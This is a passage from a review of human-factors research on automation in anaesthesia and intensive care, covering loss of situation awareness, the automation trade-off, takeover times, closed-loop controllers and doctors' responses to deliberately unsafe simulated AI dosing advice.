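Automation can lengthen most of the steps in taking back control. Kaber and Endsley, in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (1997), explain that people who no longer control a system directly often respond to a malfunction more slowly, may not know what would stabilise the system, and may have forgotten the manual skills they need. Automation also adds the step of finding out what the machine was doing. An anaesthetist who had been adjusting a pump by hand would already know its rate. How long this step takes depends largely on the display. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) gives examples of flight crews who did not get the information they needed about the autopilot's state or behaviour, and points out that this can happen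 even when the automation performs as designed. The last step, waiting for a drug to work, takes just as long whether a person or a machine gives the drug.

Automation can also leave less time to act before harm occurs. If a controller has been masking a bleed, the patient has already lost much of their reserve when the clinician takes over. Kaber and Endsley describe a similar case in aviation, in which a Boeing 747 over the Pacific gradually lost power in one engine. By their account, the pilot was unaware because the autopilot compensated for the lost power until the autopilot itself failed. The aircraft then stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it.

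### A worked example: the ventilator stops

Two unconscious patients cannot breathe for themselves, and the ventilators supporting them stop. One is a healthy adult having an operation and the other is critically ill. Their lungs still contain some oxygen, and a simple formula gives a rough idea of how long it will last:

time = lung volume × (starting oxygen fraction − 0.10) ÷ oxygen used per minute

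The 0.10 is used because blood oxygen begins to fall steeply when the gas in the lungs is down to roughly 10% oxygen. The values below are rounded and illustrative, not patient measurements. In this example, the critically ill patient has a smaller lung volume, because parts of diseased lungs collapse or fill with fluid, and uses more oxygen, because fever and severe illness can raise oxygen use.

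| | Healthy adult | Critically ill adult |
|---|---|---|
| Gas left in the lungs | 2.0 litres | 1.0 litre |
| Oxygen in that gas | 40% | 40% |
| Usable oxygen | 600 mL | 300 mL |
| Oxygen used per minute | 200 mL | 300 mL |
| Time before a steep fall | 3 minutes | 1 minute |

The estimate leaves out the oxygen already in the blood, which would give both patients slightly more time. It also leaves out blood that flows through collapsed parts of the lung without picking up oxygen, which would give the sicker patient less time. A steep fall in oxygen is a sensible deadline for getting the patient ventilated again, although it is not yet an injury.

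If the gas in the lungs were 87% oxygen, as it might be after several minutes of breathing pure oxygen, the same formula would give almost 8 minutes for the healthy adult and about two and a half for the other. Anaesthetists fill the lungs with oxygen like this before they put in a breathing tube, but they have no chance to do so before a ventilator fails in the middle of an operation.

The next table gives invented times, in seconds, for the six steps. In the first column, there is no alarm. In the second, an alarm sounds at once. In the third, the alarm sounds and the clinician immediately ventilates the patient by squeezing a bag, and investigates later.

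| Step | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm, then bag first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 30 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding out what the machine was doing | 20 | 20 | Postponed |
| Rebuilding the mental model | 30 | 30 | Postponed |
| Choosing | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Acting | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Waiting for the effect | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| **Total** | **130** | **105** | **50** |

The healthy adult has 180 seconds and would be safe in all three cases. The critically ill patient has 60, so even a clinician who responds to the alarm almost instantly would be 45 seconds late if she worked through every step in order. To act in time, she would have to start before she understood what had happened.

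Ventilating by hand is a reasonable first response to most ventilator failures, so an anaesthetist can start before she knows the cause. Low blood pressure has no equally good first response. Extra fluid helps a patient who is bleeding but can harm one whose heart is failing, so an anaesthetist who takes over from a blood pressure controller has to work out more about the cause before acting. Loss of awareness therefore matters most when the right treatment depends on the cause.

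### Endsley and Kiris's experiment

Endsley and Kiris published the best-known experiment on this delay in 1995. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends decisions using stored knowledge, and tested five levels of control. At the first level, participants made the decisions without help. At the second, the expert system recommended an option and the participants decided. At the third, it carried out its choice if they agreed, and at the fourth, it did so unless they objected. At the fifth, it decided and acted alone. The expert system then failed, and the participants had to make the decisions themselves.

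Participants with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the automation failed. How much awareness participants lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept, and they lost less with intermediate levels of automation than with full automation.

Endsley and Kiris considered several explanations. Participants might have stopped paying attention, trusted the system too much, or received poorer feedback once the computer was doing the work. They might also have understood less because they were following the computer's decisions instead of making their own. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was this shift from active to passive processing. Under automation, participants still knew the basic facts of the situation but had a weaker grasp of what those facts meant. If they had stopped paying attention, they should have lost the facts as well.

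Their conclusion affects the choice of remedy, because an alarm would remove much of a delay caused by inattention but less of one caused by passive watching. Someone who has been watching passively may hear the alarm, look at the right display, read it correctly and still need time to work out what is going on. Of the six steps, rebuilding the mental model and choosing an action probably caused most of the delay that Endsley and Kiris measured, since a user would almost certainly notice that an adviser had stopped giving advice. Their experiment therefore provides little evidence about failures that nobody notices.

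### Which part of the work should the person keep?

A second experiment, reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), divided the work between person and machine more finely. It tested 30 university students at various levels of automation. The students watched coloured boxes move towards the centre of a screen at different speeds and tried to eliminate them before they arrived. There were too many boxes to eliminate, so the students had to choose which to deal with first. Kaber and Endsley (1997) appears to describe the same experiment in more detail.

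The ten levels of automation differed in how they divided four functions between the student and the computer: monitoring the display, generating possible strategies, selecting one and carrying it out. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two, the automation failed three times, and the student had to work by hand for a minute each time. In the other two, the researchers stopped the simulation three times to ask SAGAT questions.

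Students gained most from working automation when it carried out their choices, but those who had been carrying out the actions themselves recovered best after it failed. Students recovered more slowly after using two levels of automation, "batch processing" and "automated decision making", that let them queue targets in advance. They also dealt with fewer targets once back in manual control. Kaber and Endsley suggest that these students were concentrating on future tasks and so ignored what was happening at the time, including the failure.

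Students using "automated decision making" understood the state of the task better than those working by hand, according to their SAGAT answers, yet were among the slowest to recover. This complicates the account from the navigation experiment, because a person can apparently have a good grasp of the situation and still be slow to notice or respond to a failure. An anaesthetist who has programmed an hour of infusion changes might know exactly what should happen next but take a while to realise that the pump is no longer doing it.

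This finding also suggests that thinking ahead has limited value. The air traffic controllers in Durso's study did better if they could answer questions about the future, but here planning ahead seems to have drawn attention away from the present. The two findings are compatible if performance depends on whether a person keeps checking the forecast against events.

The students were playing a simple game. It failed三 times in ten minutes, so they must soon have learned to expect more failures. An anaesthetist who has used a controller for a year without trouble would be much less prepared. The experiment is more useful for comparing ways of dividing the work than for estimating how long anyone takes to recover.

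### What 18 experiments show together

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments of this kind in a meta-analysis. They ranked the systems within each experiment from less to more automated. A system counted as more automated if it did more of the work at a given stage or took on a later stage, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information. They then tested whether performance rose or fell as automation increased.

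Their measure was Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rank orders. A value of +1 means the orders match exactly, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means there is no consistent relationship.

| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments with data | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails and people take over | 9 | −0.34 |
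| Workload, as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

In the meta-analysis, more automation went with better routine performance but worse performance after a failure. Wickens and his colleagues call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has further to fall. The experiment by Endsley and Kiris supports only the finding about failures, because the meta-analysis lists no result for routine performance from it. In that experiment, awareness and performance after the failure both declined as automation increased (tau of about −0.84 for each), but participants did not find the work easier (tau of zero for workload).

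Onnasch and colleagues also looked for where the trade-off worsened, using six experiments that compared systems that only supply or analyse information with systems that also help choose the action. In these, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. This boundary separates two common kinds of decision support: software that warns of low blood pressure and software that recommends a treatment for it. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that people who may have to take over should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions.

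The figure of −0.90 deserves caution, though. Judging by the results listed in the meta-analysis, only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after people resumed manual control, and both came from the same research group in Berlin. Tau is also based on ranks, so it shows how consistently performance declined but not by how many seconds or errors. Most of the participants were students, and Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the lack of studies with real operators in complex settings is an obvious drawback of the meta-analysis.

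### Does the trade-off appear in experts?

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that it did. In an earlier exchange, they had questioned whether anyone could use experimental data to predict performance in a reasonably complex system. They held that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so combining results from simple systems may not help predict performance in complex ones.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then tested the trade-off with licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews worked through realistic procedures with varying degrees of computer assistance. Situation awareness rose with more automation, the reverse of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The expected changes in workload and in performance after a failure did not appear.

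Wickens and colleagues replied that the study had not tested their claim, mainly because the computer system that guided the crews through their procedures worked throughout. The failure was in the plant, where a valve did not close. A working assistant might well help a crew deal with a stuck valve, but that does not show how the crew would manage if the assistant itself stopped or gave wrong instructions.

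They also objected to the measure of awareness, which asked operators how important various plant measurements were. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The study had only eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to detect a difference, and it did not measure routine performance for comparison with performance after the failure. The crews' own ratings of out-of-the-loop problems did follow the predicted pattern, and Wickens and colleagues thought Jamieson and Skraaning had given the ratings too little weight.

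The objection about the valve is a good one, but the valve is still relevant to hospitals. A patient who starts to bleed while the controller is working is like the stuck valve, while a controller that stops is like the failure Wickens and colleagues wanted to see. Clinicians have to cope with both, and automation might help with one while making the other worse.

Skraaning and Jamieson (2024) argued in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* that researchers define automation failure too narrowly or too broadly, which limits what their models can explain. A narrow definition that counts only broken components would miss some failures in medicine. For example, the sensor for an arterial pressure line has to be level with the heart. If it slips 10 centimetres too low, the reading rises by about 7 mmHg, and a controller that adjusts noradrenaline to hold a target pressure will cut the dose.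 The patient's real pressure is then too low, although the screen shows it on target and no component has broken.

Wickens and colleagues conclude that the question is open, which seems right. The laboratory evidence for a trade-off is reasonably consistent but comes mostly from novices doing simple tasks. The best-known contrary result comes from experts doing realistic work, but the study was not originally designed to test the effect. We cannot tell from either how large the trade-off would be for an experienced anaesthetist.

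### The cost of a reliable machine

The experiments above mostly vary how much the machine does. Endsley argues that more reliable automation also leaves its supervisor less able to step in when it fails, because complacency becomes more likely and the supervisor gets less practice at taking over.

Some invented numbers show what is at stake. The risk of harm in any one operation is roughly

chance that the controller fails × chance that the clinician then fails to recover in time

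A more reliable controller may reduce harm only slightly if clinicians become worse at taking over when it fails. Suppose that a controller fails in 1 operation out of 1,000 and that clinicians fail to recover in time in 5% of those cases, so 50 patients are harmed per million operations. A new controller fails in only 1 operation out of 10,000. If clinicians still failed to recover in 5% of cases, 5 patients per million would be harmed. But if that rate rose to 40% because clinicians check less and are out of practice, 40 patients per million would be harmed, only a fifth fewer than with the old controller.

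The better machine would cause more harm than the old one only if the clinicians' failure rate rose more than tenfold, from 5% to over 50%. If the rate had been 20% to begin with, this would be impossible, since even a 100% failure rate would be only five times as high. The estimate of 5 per million depends on clinicians remaining as good a fallback as before. Endsley's argument is a reason not to assume that they do, but it is not a reason to prefer unreliable machines.

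Nobody has measured these percentages for closed-loop controllers, and the calculation depends on how steeply the clinicians' failure rate rises. Gouraud and colleagues found that mind wandering did not depend on the automation's reliability, which is one reason to doubt that the rise is always steep.

### Getting the controls back is not the same as understanding

Car makers face the same problem with self-driving cars that may ask the driver to take over. Studies of these cars usually measure takeover time from the request until the driver first steers or brakes, which doesn't show whether the driver has understood the situation.

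*Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* (Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues, 2025) measured the two separately. Fifteen licensed drivers used a driving simulator through the console of a da Vinci surgical robot, fitted with a steering wheel. The console was useful because drivers could see the road only with their heads inside it, so the researchers could be sure that nobody was watching before the handover.

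The car drove itself for 40 to 60 seconds while the driver looked away and typed a text message. An alarm then sounded and the driver had to take control. In two of the four scenarios, a pedestrian had stepped into the road, and the other two were false alarms. Each kind occurred once with oncoming traffic and once without. The alarm came 3 seconds before the car would reach the pedestrian's position. After each scenario, drivers answered questions about what had happened and what had been around them.

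Drivers who crashed took 2.82 seconds on average to use the controls, and those who did not crash took 2.7. Takeover time was not significantly related to collisions or awareness. Drivers with higher awareness had fewer collisions in the last two scenarios (correlations of about −0.60 and −0.55), but across all four scenarios the relationship was weak and not statistically significant. Drivers' awareness improved over the session, but their takeover times did not.

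The researchers take this to mean that comprehension, Endsley's level 2, matters more to a successful takeover than how quickly the driver responds. The experiment fits that idea but is too small to establish it. Some of the questions were about details such as the colour of the pedestrian's trousers or the position of a bus stop, so the scores partly reflect memory for scenery. Drivers also answered after the event, when a collision could have affected what they remembered. They took 2.7 seconds on average to take over, which left only about 0.3 of the 3 seconds to act, and this may be why a slightly faster response made no difference.

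When asked what had caused the alarm in the last scenario, a false alarm on an empty road, only 60% of the drivers correctly answered that it was the automation. The other six had taken over the car without finding out why the alarm had sounded. In an operating theatre, a clinician who did the same might treat a patient for low blood pressure when the fault was in the sensor.

Levendovics and colleagues cite times of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds for drivers to take back control in planned or unhurried transitions, depending partly on how absorbed the driver was in something else. A design based on the average time would give the slowest drivers far too little.

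### Why the seconds from cars do not apply to a ward

Takeover times from the driving studies, such as 3 or even 26 seconds, can't be applied directly to clinicians. The studies measure from when an alarm sounds, but a clinician may have to notice the failure without one. They also stop measuring when the driver first moves the controls, and at the equivalent point a clinician would still have much to do to regain control.

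A driver who looks up can usually see the danger, but the cause of a patient's low blood pressure is often out of sight. To find it, the anaesthetist may need to examine the patient, ask the surgeon or wait for a blood test. Treatment is also slower than braking, because a drug has to circulate before it works and blood for a transfusion may have to come from another part of the hospital.

The driver in these studies is also sitting at the controls, whereas an intensive care nurse may be with another patient when a ventilator fails. Walking to the bed could take longer than the whole takeover in the simulator. A driver who doesn't understand what is happening can often stop the car and think, but a patient keeps using oxygen while the nurse works out what is wrong.

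Clinicians have some advantages over drivers. Many patients deteriorate over minutes rather than seconds, and a colleague may notice the problem or start treatment while the anaesthetist is still looking for the cause. Clinicians may therefore be no less successful than drivers at taking back control, even if they take much longer. To find out whether there is enough time, researchers have to measure how long clinicians take to regain control from a particular machine and compare that with how quickly a particular kind of patient comes to harm.

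## What have studies of anaesthetists and intensive care staff found?

Researchers have compared automatic anaesthetic records with handwritten ones, counted how often staff adjust closed-loop ventilators, given intensive care doctors dangerous computer advice to see whether they noticed, and searched incident reports for lapses of awareness. No published study appears to have measured how long an anaesthetist or an intensive care nurse takes to regain control of a patient after a closed-loop controller fails.

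### Automatic anaesthetic records

As early as 1986, Noel suggested that anaesthetists might attend less to the patient if automatic records meant they no longer had to read the vital signs and write them down (cited in Tse, Li and colleagues, 2020, *Comparison of the Effects of Automated and Manual Record Keeping*). In 1995 Loeb timed how quickly anaesthetists noticed abnormal values on a monitor, and found that they were no less vigilant when a machine or an assistant kept the record. The 1997 study of cardiac anaesthesia described earlier used a flashing alarm light and also found no effect. Both experiments tested only whether anaesthetists saw something, which is the first of Endsley's three levels.

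Tse and colleagues set out to test all three. They randomly assigned 20 anaesthetists at a Hong Kong hospital to automatic or handwritten records, ten to each. Each took over a simulated patient from a senior colleague during an emergency below-knee amputation. The case lasted 45 minutes, with quiet periods before and after three events: pain from the tourniquet, its release, and bleeding.

To test vigilance, a nurse made a noise with the surgical suction tube six times, and the researchers counted how many times each anaesthetist noticed. To test awareness, an experimenter asked each participant nine questions by mobile phone, using SPAM, which leaves the displays in view. The questions included how much blood the patient had lost, what had caused the low blood pressure, and how the pressure would change if nobody intervened. Participants also rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index,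 a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Automatic record | Handwritten record |
|---|---|---|
| Suction sounds noticed (mean) | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Awareness questions answered correctly (median) | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| Workload (mean) | 34.2 | 46.7 |
| Share of working time spent on the record (mean) | 26.0% | 33.7% |
| Completeness of the record (median) | 100% | 75% |

Automatic record-keeping clearly saved work and produced a better record. The matching figures for vigilance and awareness are much less informative than they look.

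Individual vigilance scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points in each group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups, calculated from the published figures, runs from about 30 points (nearly two of the six sounds) in favour of the automatic record to about 30 points against it. Tse and colleagues conclude that automatic records reduce workload "without compromising vigilance", but their data are compatible with a substantial loss or gain in vigilance.

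Tse and colleagues calculated that their study had a statistical power of 0.13 for awareness. Power is the probability that a study will detect a difference of a given size if the difference is real, and researchers usually aim for at least 0.8. At 0.13, a study would miss a real difference of that size 87 times out of 100. The study was therefore likely to find no significant difference whether or not the automatic record reduced awareness, and Tse and colleagues rightly call the result inconclusive.

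A larger study with the same questions might not settle the matter either. The median participant answered eight of the nine correctly, which left little room for one group to do better than the other. The study also scored only accuracy, although SPAM mainly measures speed. One of the three questions about the future asked what would happen to the patient's haemoglobin level without treatment. The marking scheme accepted either a rise or a fall, each with its own justification, so an anaesthetist with a poor grasp of the case could have got the question right.

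The comparison may also have favoured the automatic record. The hospital trains its junior anaesthetists to use the automatic system, so the researchers had to teach the other group to keep records by hand. The unfamiliar chart could have raised that group's workload and made them miss more sounds, which would hide any harm from automation.

It is also unclear what the anaesthetists did with the time they saved. The share of time they spent watching the patient, giving treatment and talking to the surgical team did not differ significantly between the groups. This is one of the few studies to record how clinicians used spare attention, so the result matters for the argument that automation frees attention for the patient.

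The most worrying result is that anaesthetists in both groups, with and without automation, missed more than two in five of the suction sounds, which they often rely on as a sign of bleeding. Writing down the blood pressure by hand evidently did not keep them alert to everything else in the room.

Even a large study of automated record-keepers that found no loss of awareness would be weak evidence about closed-loop controllers, because an anaesthetist using a record-keeper still chooses and gives every treatment. When the simulated patient bled, the blood pressure fell on the monitor and the participant had to respond. A controller would have masked the bleeding for a while. A controller that fails also leaves the patient without treatment, which is more serious than the gap in the chart left by a failed record-keeper.

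### Attention and workload under closed-loop control

When a controller adjusts the anaesthetic to keep the patient at a set depth of anaesthesia, anaesthetists make far fewer changes by hand and look less often at the controller and the depth monitor. Looking less may be sensible if the controller works well, or it may be complacency. An observer can't tell which by counting glances, or whether the anaesthetist's understanding of the patient has changed as a result.

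Closed-loop ventilation has a larger literature. *Effects of closed loop ventilation on ventilator settings* (Goossen, Schultz and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 51 randomised trials of six commercial systems in intensive care. Judging by the results it lists, only 16 of the trials reported on workload, and 15 of those favoured the closed loop. Most of them measured workload by counting how often staff changed the ventilator's settings. Single trials also found fewer alarms, fewer blood gas tests, and less time spent at the ventilator or approaching it.

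Goossen and colleagues conclude that no trial has studied workload in sufficient detail. They collected data on ventilator settings, safety, patient outcomes and workload, but not on awareness.

The trials treat fewer manual adjustments as a benefit, which they are for a short-staffed unit. But each adjustment also gave the nurse a reason to ask why the patient needed it. Counting adjustments can't show whether nurses who no longer get those prompts still notice when a patient is getting worse.

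The evidence on automatic oxygen control is similar. *Closed-loop oxygen control for critically ill patients*, a 2024 meta-analysis, found seven studies that measured staff workload and combined four of them. The combined result suggests that automatic control may reduce workload, but results varied considerably between studies. After excluding studies with some risk of bias, the researchers estimated that 83% of the remaining variation came from real differences between the studies rather than chance.

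Clinicians sometimes take control from these machines during trials. In one of the ventilation trials that Goossen and colleagues reviewed, staff had to stop the closed-loop mode in a large proportion of patients. In *Clinical efficacy and safety of automatic remifentanil administration*, a 2025 trial in burn surgery, a system adjusted the painkiller dose using a monitor that estimates the body's response to pain. Clinicians interrupted the automatic mode in 9 patients, or 35% of those who received it.

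However, the software in the burns trial did not malfunction, so the clinicians chose to make these interruptions. A clinician who decides to take over has already noticed a reason to do so. When software fails unexpectedly, the clinician has to notice the failure before responding to it, and may miss it.

Ito and colleagues say that research on closed-loop anaesthesia has largely overlooked even planned handovers, the manual switches at the beginning and end of an operation. They say these switches add to the load on anaesthetists, who already have to move constantly between tasks.

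A simulator would be a practical way to test how anaesthetists take over when an automated controller stops. Waldrop, Murray and Boulet (2009), in *Management of anesthesia equipment failure*, gave trainee anaesthetists simulated equipment failures and found this a reliable way of assessing their skill. Researchers could similarly let a controller run without incident for an hour, stop it, and time how long the anaesthetist took to notice, find the cause and stabilise the patient.

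### Do intensive care doctors notice dangerous advice?

Clinicians who use decision support need to understand the patient well enough to recognise bad advice, even though they don't have to take over a running treatment when the advice is wrong. A group at Imperial College London has studied this in sepsis treatment, where doctors have to choose doses of fluid and noradrenaline with no agreed best dose for a particular patient.

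In the first experiment in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues gave 86 intensive care doctors 16 written cases each. For some cases, the doctors saw only the patient's details. For others, they also saw what other doctors had prescribed, an AI system's recommended doses, or those doses with a list of the patient measurements that had most influenced the system.

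The AI's recommendation shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres per hour compared with the cases where doctors had no help. Adding the explanation made no real difference: the shift was 85. Seeing other doctors' prescriptions shifted the dose by 70, which was not statistically significant. How useful the doctors found the explanations did not predict how closely they followed the explained advice, and some said the measurements on the list made little physiological sense.

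This experiment shows that advice can change what doctors prescribe. It couldn't determine whether the changes were for the better, because none of the advice was deliberately unsafe and the cases had no agreed correct answer.

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested how 38 intensive care doctors responded to unsafe AI advice. The doctors worked in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis. For each one, the doctor examined the patient, chose doses of fluid and noradrenaline for the next hour, saw the AI's recommendation and then chose again. The doctors did not know that the researchers had written the recommendations themselves and had made two of the six unsafe, with extreme doses of one or both treatments.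 One of the unsafe recommendations was a dramatic increase in noradrenaline for a patient with leaking heart valves and raised blood pressure.

The researchers then asked each doctor whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. They would therefore have let about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations go ahead.

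The paper's abstract gives a higher rejection rate for unsafe advice, 92%. That figure also counts doctors who did not stop the advice but wanted a senior colleague's opinion or, if already senior, a second opinion. Festor and colleagues reason that the colleague would most likely have rejected it. This is plausible, and requests for help rose to 57% of cases after unsafe advice. But doctors had asked for help in 40% of cases before seeing any advice, so a request doesn't show that the doctor had spotted the danger. Asking for help is also useful only if a colleague is free.

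A doctor can also reject a recommendation and still be influenced by it. Festor and colleagues measured this with a simple ratio:

influence = (final dose − first dose) ÷ (recommended dose − first dose)

The score is 0 if the doctor ignored the advice and 1 if the doctor adopted it completely. Suppose a doctor first chooses 0.10 µg/kg/min of noradrenaline, the software recommends 0.50, and the doctor settles on 0.18. The influence score is 0.08 ÷ 0.40, or 0.2. This doctor might well say she would stop the machine from giving 0.50, and the study would count her as having caught the error, even though she raised her own dose by 80%.

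The figures in this example are invented, but this could really happen. Festor and colleagues found no significant difference in influence between safe and unsafe advice. Noradrenaline doses shifted by an average of 0.08 µg/kg/min after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice, probably because the unsafe recommendations were so far from what the doctors had first chosen. Fluid doses, however, shifted less after unsafe advice (40 millilitres per hour) than after safe advice (80).

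For one of the two unsafe recommendations, the nurse, following a script, then tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. This rarely worked, but two junior doctors who had planned to stop the unsafe treatment agreed to let it continue. A colleague's confidence in a machine can evidently add to the machine's influence, although two cases are too few to show how often this happens.

There are several reasons to expect doctors to catch fewer errors on a real ward:

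- **The errors were large.** Festor and colleagues acknowledge that using extreme doses may have made the advice easier to reject.
- **They were also common.** A third of the recommendations were unsafe, far more than any hospital would accept from a product it had bought. Doctors who have seen hundreds of good recommendations in a row have less reason to be suspicious.
- **The doctors had time, and had already made up their minds.** They examined each patient and committed themselves to a dose before the advice appeared. They therefore had a fresh mental model to check it against, which a busy doctor who sees the recommendation first might not have.

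On the other hand, a real nurse might question a dangerous dose instead of defending it, and a real doctor could watch how the patient responded to a small change before making a bigger one. The experiment is good evidence that experienced staff can recognise extreme advice when they know the patient. We can't tell from it how well they would do after letting the software keep track of the patient for several hours.

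By comparison, Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. Much of the gap may be because the general practitioners were working outside a specialty, while the intensive care doctors were judging treatments they use regularly.

### Did the explanations help?

Developers often propose explanations as a safeguard, reasoning that doctors who can see why the software recommends a dose will spot mistakes more easily. The simulated ward displayed four kinds of explanation at once: how much better the software rated its chosen dose than the alternatives, the patient's predicted risk of death, which measurements had mattered most, and which past patients had most influenced the software's training.

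Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, analysed where 19 of the 38 doctors looked, because the eye-tracking equipment did not work well enough for the rest. Doctors looked at the AI screen more when its advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) against 704 for safe advice. Nearly all of the extra fixations were on the recommended dose. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, a difference that was not statistically significant.

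The researchers say that they had too few doctors to detect a difference in attention to the explanations, so the eye-tracking results do not show that doctors ignored them. They do show again that doctors' opinions of explanations are a poor guide to how much they use them. The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness on average, but those who rated a given explanation higher did not look at it more.

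The doctors also didn't look back significantly more at the patient, the monitor or the chart after unsafe advice. Festor and colleagues take this as a sign that the doctors weren't trying to work out why the advice was wrong. But the doctors may not have needed to look again, because they had just examined the patient. A doctor who already knows that the blood pressure is high can reject a large dose of noradrenaline without rechecking the monitor.

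Neither experiment could have shown whether explanations help doctors reject unsafe advice. The experiment with written cases compared advice with and without an explanation, but none of the advice was deliberately unsafe. The simulated ward experiment included unsafe advice but always showed explanations beside it. To test this, a study would need to give some doctors unsafe advice with an explanation and others the same advice without one.

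Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, object more generally to experiments of this kind. They argue that asking whether a clinician accepts or rejects a recommendation misses much of what happens in practice. A clinician may follow one part of the advice and ignore another. Wrong advice may do some good, for instance by prompting a doctor to order a test that turns out to be useful. A tool that seems helpful in an experiment may be pointless on the ward if its advice appears after the doctor has entered the order.

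The Imperial experiments partly meet this objection, because they recorded the doses doctors chose as well as whether they agreed. However, the doctors in the simulated ward could choose only the doses of fluid and noradrenaline for the next hour. They could not order a scan, change the antibiotic or check on the patient again in ten minutes, which a doctor unsure about a recommendation might well do first.

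### Awareness errors in 200 incident reports

Unlike simulations, incident reports concern real patients. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* (Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues, 2016) analysed 200 consecutive eligible reports from a German system in which hospital staff anonymously describe errors and near misses. About half concerned anaesthesia and 18% intensive care, with the rest from recovery rooms, patient transport and elsewhere. For each report, two experts identified the critical action or omission and judged whether faulty situation awareness had led to it.

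Of the 200 reports, 163 (81.5%) involved an awareness error. Errors of perception occurred in 38% of all reports, errors of comprehension in 31.5% and errors of projection in 12%.

Some of the reports involve equipment that a closed-loop controller would depend on. In one, a nurse had set up two syringe pumps the wrong way round, so the pump programmed for propofol was delivering remifentanil and vice versa. The display named the programmed drug in small letters. Staff became suspicious because the first syringe of remifentanil was still not empty after hours of supposedly high infusion rates. A controller connected to those pumps would have adjusted the wrong drug each time.

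In another report, an anaesthetist took over a patient from a colleague near the end of an operation, after what he called a detailed handover. He replaced an empty infusion bag, and the new fluid apparently flushed concentrated adrenaline out of the tubing and into the patient, whose systolic blood pressure rose to 250 mmHg. Either nobody had told him about the adrenaline in the line or he had forgotten. Clinicians can at least ask a colleague what they have left running, but this report suggests that important details can be lost even when the handover is in person.

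The figure of 81.5% depends on the judgement of the two experts. In 90% of the reports, they initially agreed on whether there was an awareness error, but they agreed on its level in only 67%. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.69 for the first judgement and 0.48 for the second, where 1 is perfect agreement. When related errors occurred at several levels, the experts recorded only the most basic one, which increases the share of perception errors. Like the readers of the aviation reports, they also judged with hindsight.

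The figure also doesn't show how dangerous a lapse of awareness is, because the study didn't compare the incidents with operations that went well. The anaesthetists in Hong Kong missed nearly half of the suction sounds in a simulation, so lapses may be common in ordinary operations too. If four in five uneventful operations also contained a lapse, finding lapses in four in five incidents would not be evidence that lapses cause incidents.

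Schulz and colleagues checked whether awareness errors were more common in reports that involved a medical device and found no association, so the study does not show that automation was to blame. It doesn't rule out automation as a cause either, because "medical device" covers everything from a simple pump to a ventilator, and the reports date from 2013, when few anaesthetists used closed-loop controllers. Masking might also be missing from such reports altogether, because a clinician would have to realise that a machine had hidden a patient's decline before reporting it.

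Schulz and colleagues compare their results with an earlier analysis of 143 aviation incidents. Failures of perception made up 76% of awareness errors in the aviation incidents and about 47% in the German reports, while failures of comprehension made up 20% and about 39%. Different coding could explain some of this, but Schulz and colleagues suggest that the work itself differs. Pilots always have the same instruments, while anaesthetists have to decide what to measure and look for other information, and often have less standardised training. If they are right, aviation remedies that mainly draw attention to missed signals will help anaesthetists less than they helped pilots.

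### Simulators, incident reports and working systems

Only a simulator lets researchers cause a dangerous failure on purpose and give every clinician the same one. With random assignment and enough participants, they can show that a machine caused a loss of awareness or a slow recovery. But participants know they are in a study and probably expect something to go wrong. Tse and colleagues point out that their case contained critical events, while many real operations contain none, and that complacency might appear only in uneventful operations. A 45-minute case is also much too short to reproduce a year of working with a machine that has never failed.

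Incident reports can bring together rare events from many hospitals and reveal problems that nobody thought to simulate, such as adrenaline left in a line. They cannot show how often a problem occurs, because staff report only a minority of incidents and the reports don't record how many times the same equipment worked as it should. A hundred reports about a controller could mean that it is dangerous, or that it is widely used by staff who report incidents conscientiously.

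By observing systems in everyday use, researchers can see what clinicians do with them, including workarounds like those of the cardiac anaesthetists who fixed the layout of their new monitor. They can also measure how much work a machine saves, as in the ventilation trials. But failures may be too rare to observe. At the invented failure rate used earlier, one operation in 1,000, researchers would have to watch about 3,000 operations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

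Clinicians interrupt a controller far more often than it breaks, as the burns trial shows, and the controller can record the time of each interruption automatically. Researchers could compare those times with the patient's vital signs to see how far the patient had deteriorated before someone stepped in, and how long the patient took to recover. They would still be studying only clinicians who had noticed a problem, but they could do so with real patients and without waiting for a failure.

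## What happens to surgeons and endoscopists when a machine shares the procedure?

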